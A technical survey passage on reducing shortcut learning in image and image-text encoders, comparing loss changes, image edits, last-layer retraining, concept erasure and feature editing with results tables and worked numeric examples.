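Adversarial training, which trains a model against worst-case changes to the image, may not solve the problem either. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images that lack the usual cues for their class, adjusting for the models' general accuracy, and adversarially trained ResNets did worst. The models were ordinary classifiers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an encoder repaired with GARD, but it is a reason to test the repaired encoder for natural shortcuts.

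### Changing the loss

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification (IFM) to counter feature suppression by keeping a shortcut from making pairs too easy to match. For an embedding v with correct match v⁺ and wrong candidates v₁⁻ to v_m⁻, IFM moves v⁺ away from v and the wrong candidates towards v, each by at most ε, in the direction that raises the loss most.

That direction turns out to be v itself. Since v has length 1, moving the match by −εv lowers its similarity to v by exactly ε, and moving a wrong candidate by εv raises its similarity by the same amount. The modified loss therefore needs no search:

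$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{\exp\big((v\cdot v^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((v\cdot v^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau\big)+\sum_{i}\exp\big((v\cdot v_i^{-}+\varepsilon)/\tau\big)}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In the earlier example of the dog with a patch and a banana caption, once the encoder has learned the patch, the image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of three others. At a temperature of 0.1, the gradient is then only about 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the modified loss treats the similarities as 0.8 and 0.2, and its gradient is about 0.07. The average of the two gradients is about four times the original, so the pair still has some influence on training.

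IFM adds no computing time, and the developer doesn't need to know the shortcut or label any groups. On Robinson and colleagues' synthetic images, it made linear probes better at recognising colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested, whereas changing the temperature alone had improved some features only at the expense of others. The gains on photographs were small, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. On medical images, the embeddings explained 61.5% of the variation in one lung-function measure, up from 56.6%, while several other measures hardly changed.

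Better probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut. The formula gives some reason for doubt because it depends only on the total similarity, whatever feature produced it. An encoder can respond to the harder task by learning the object's shape or by relying even more on the shortcut.

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* tested this on image-text models. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues pasted a number onto each image in handwritten digits and added the same number to the end of its captions. They trained the models on these pairs and tested retrieval on pairs without added numbers. As a control, they added numbers to only the images or only the captions, which did little or no harm, so the harm from matching numbers wasn't just due to digits covering important parts of the images.

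They compared IFM with latent target decoding (LTD). Under LTD, the model must also use its own embedding of a caption to predict the embedding that a separate sentence model gives the same caption, so the caption encoder can't keep the number and discard the rest. The developer needs a sentence model they trust, but doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

The scores below add up six recall rates, so a perfect model would get 600. All are for test data without the numbers:

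| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and LTD | With numbers and IFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

IFM recovered about half of the performance CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, but none of what VSE++ had lost. The researchers only fine-tuned CLIP, whereas they trained VSE++ from scratch. A likely reason for the difference is that CLIP already had useful features that IFM could help preserve, while VSE++ could meet the harder loss by matching the numbers more confidently. LTD helped both models but never restored their original scores.

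Neither method reduces performance much when there is no artificial shortcut. LTD left CLIP unchanged and raised VSE++ from 409.0 to 419.6 on Flickr30k, while IFM lowered VSE++ by about 9 points. The artificial shortcut is a harsher test than most natural cases because a unique number identifies each image perfectly, which a background or logo never does. The shortcut did less damage when the researchers used fewer distinct numbers.

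### Changing the images

A developer who knows the shortcut can make it unreliable in the training images, as SimCLR does by distorting colours. If the shortcut is the background, the developer can cut out the object and paste it onto random scenes.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested such edits on classifiers trained with labels. On Waterbirds, exact edits raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut that the model handles worst, from 74.1% to 94.0%. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car, it rose from 20.0% to 94.1%.

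Those edits were exact because both datasets consist of cut-outs on separate backgrounds. When a generative image editor made the changes instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background. The edited data did not improve results on CelebA, a dataset of faces in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair.

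Bad edits can also do harm. In a variant of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited images and kept the old label. When the other edits changed only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Similarly, a few poisoned pairs in the clean set undid most of the benefit of repairing backdoored models.

If a second network finds the edits, nobody has to know the shortcut. Robinson and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network alters images to make a self-supervised task harder, and report that this method can prevent pixel-level shortcuts. They change embeddings instead because altering an image's meaning is much more difficult.

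Alavi's attempt supports that view. In it, a network learned to propose edits, and CLIP was supposed to reject those that damaged the object. The network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 24.0%, barely higher than with no remedy.

These results need independent confirmation. *Peel, Don't Whack* is a preprint by a single researcher, who reports using AI tools to develop the theory, write the code, and run the experiments. Most of the tests used classifiers, and nobody has shown how well the same edits would work in contrastive pretraining.

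### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real images usually contain several shortcuts, which don't always point to the same answer. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* reports that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut often increased its reliance on others, even with methods designed to combat shortcuts. On UrbanCars, Alavi found that a method that gives more weight to misclassified examples removed the gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the nearby object to 16.4 points.

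Alavi's simplified model shows how this can happen. Each feature has a fixed strength and votes for or against the correct answer. With s_c as the strength of the object itself and s_j as that of shortcut j, the margin is

$$M=s_c+\sum_{\text{shortcuts that agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{shortcuts that mislead}}s_j$$

and the model is right if M is positive. The sums include only shortcuts that the model still uses.

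Suppose the bird has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the watermark 1.5. For a waterbird on water with a misleading watermark, the margin is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the model is right. If a developer makes the model ignore backgrounds, the margin drops to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model gets the same picture wrong. The watermark's strength hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it.

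In the worst case, when both cues mislead, the margin still rises from −2.5 to −0.5. The model would be right in every case only if the bird were stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, so the developer has to remove enough of the strong shortcuts, but not every shortcut.

In Alavi's Waterbirds variant, removing the background shortcut reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases and reached 98.2% when both shortcuts were removed.

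The effect was far larger in a test on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Training the model to ignore four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead it. A developer who tests only for the shortcuts they removed would miss this drop. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly argues that passing a test for a known shortcut doesn't show that the model now uses meaningful features.

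### Retraining the last layer

An encoder can represent both the bird and the background well, and the fault may then lie in how the classifier weights them. *Spurious Feature Eraser* argues that CLIP contains both kinds of features and that its zero-shot predictions often rely on the spurious ones. Its method adjusts the text prompt for each test image using altered copies of that image, and leaves the encoder unchanged.

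In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the developer also freezes the encoder and trains only a new last layer, using data in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common. The developer needs to know what the shortcut is and have examples labeled with both class and shortcut, though this set can be much smaller than the original training data.

Alavi's tests include DFR on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. These are the worst-group accuracies:

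| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 44.1% |

The shortcut in the Spawrious benchmark is the location. DFR did much better on CelebA than any image-editing method, probably because gender labels are easier to get than convincing edits.

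Removing spurious correlations requires balanced data. *Spuriosity Rankings* trained a linear classifier for ImageNet on CLIP's frozen image encoder, and robustness to missing cues dropped significantly. The encoder was unchanged, so the new layer must have put more weight on the spurious features than CLIP's captions did.

Retraining the last layer can't recover features the encoder never learned. Alavi also retrained the last layer on edited images, without group labels. With a pretrained network on the Waterbirds variant, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. With a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, it reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The missing features weren't apparent from that network's accuracy on ordinary test images, which was 99.2%.

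The method fixes one classifier for one task. The encoder keeps its shortcuts, so everyone who builds something else on it has to find and correct them again. Kauffmann and colleagues consider this unsustainable for encoders with many users and argue for correcting the encoder itself.

### Erasing a direction from the embedding

Linear concept erasure changes the embedding once, for all later uses. It assumes that a feature such as "water in the background" corresponds to a direction in the representation space. A simple way to find that direction is to take the mean embedding μ₁ of images with the feature and the mean μ₀ of images without it, and scale the difference to length 1:

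$$u=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|}$$

Erasure then removes the part of each embedding z that lies along u:

$$z'=z-(z\cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose the embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A classifier adds the first number to twice the second and labels the image "waterbird" if the result is positive, so it relies too much on the background. If the developer measures the means on balanced data, the first number averages to zero in both groups, so μ₁ is (0, 1), μ₀ is (0, −1), and u is (0, 1). Erasing u sets the second number to zero, and the classifier then labels all four combinations of bird and background correctly.

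On unbalanced data the direction comes out wrong. If seven in eight birds on water are waterbirds and seven in eight birds on land are landbirds, the means are (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, −1), so u is (0.6, 0.8). It now contains part of the bird as well as the background:

| Image | Embedding | Score before erasure | Score after erasing (0, 1) | Score after erasing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | −0.08 |
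| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.56 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | 0.08 |

After the wrong erasure, the classifier gets every image wrong. A new classifier could correct the signs, but birds in their usual surroundings would remain hard to tell apart because their embeddings are now almost the same. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage, since a real embedding has hundreds of dimensions and others would also contain information about the bird. The developer still needs labels for the shortcut, and either balanced groups or class labels to correct the imbalance.

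Erasing even a correct direction removes only the linear information about a feature. Suppose two other numbers in the embedding are equal when the image shows water, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite when it shows land, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If both versions are equally common within each group, both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the formula gives no direction to erase. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for water and −1 for land. A network with more than one layer on top of the encoder could compute that product and still use the background. Erasure therefore protects zero-shot classification and linear probes better than it protects fine-tuning or a language model that processes the embeddings further.

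Erasure is poorly suited to removing backdoors, even when the trigger is known. The trigger moves image embeddings towards the target caption, so its direction overlaps with the concept's. Erasing that direction could stop the patch from producing "banana", but it might also make the model worse at recognising bananas.

### Editing features inside the encoder

Some methods intervene earlier in the network, where a feature may be easier to isolate than in the final embedding. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the trucks with a logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images stayed at about 85%. They had to know that text was the problem, but they didn't retrain the encoder. The published results don't include a task that depends on reading, such as recognising a shop by its sign,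 where one would expect accuracy to fall.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a more detailed breakdown. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active for any image. Ideally each one corresponds to something a person can name. The method splits the training images by whether they contain the shortcut and selects the features that are more active when they do:

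$$F=\big\{\,j:\ \text{mean of }f_j\text{ with the shortcut}>\text{mean of }f_j\text{ without it}+\tau\,\big\}$$

Here f_j is the activity of feature j, and the threshold τ determines how many features the method selects. The method then sets the selected features to zero, one layer at a time. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 and looked for one that helped the worst group without harming the others too much.

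This method requires labels for the shortcut and, like linear erasure, compares means. If most pictures with water also show waterbirds, features for webbed feet or long bills could pass the threshold along with those for water. A person can inspect the selected features and correct such mistakes, which isn't possible with a single direction in the embedding.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) avoids labelled images altogether by analysing the weights. It splits weight matrices in the last four layers of a large CLIP model into 4,096 components, using singular value decomposition:

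$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component reads one direction of its input, v_i, and writes to one direction of its output, u_i, with strength σ_i. The method describes each component with up to five concepts, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely these relate to "background" or "location". The method then sets σ_i to zero for every component rated 3 or higher. The researchers applied this method to Waterbirds.

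The user still has to name the kind of shortcut in advance, and the method relies on a language model's judgment about words instead of a measurement on images. A component that the language model associates with "lake" may also help CLIP recognise boats. Because the edit changes the encoder for every task, its effect on tasks that require identifying the location matters as much as the gain on Waterbirds.
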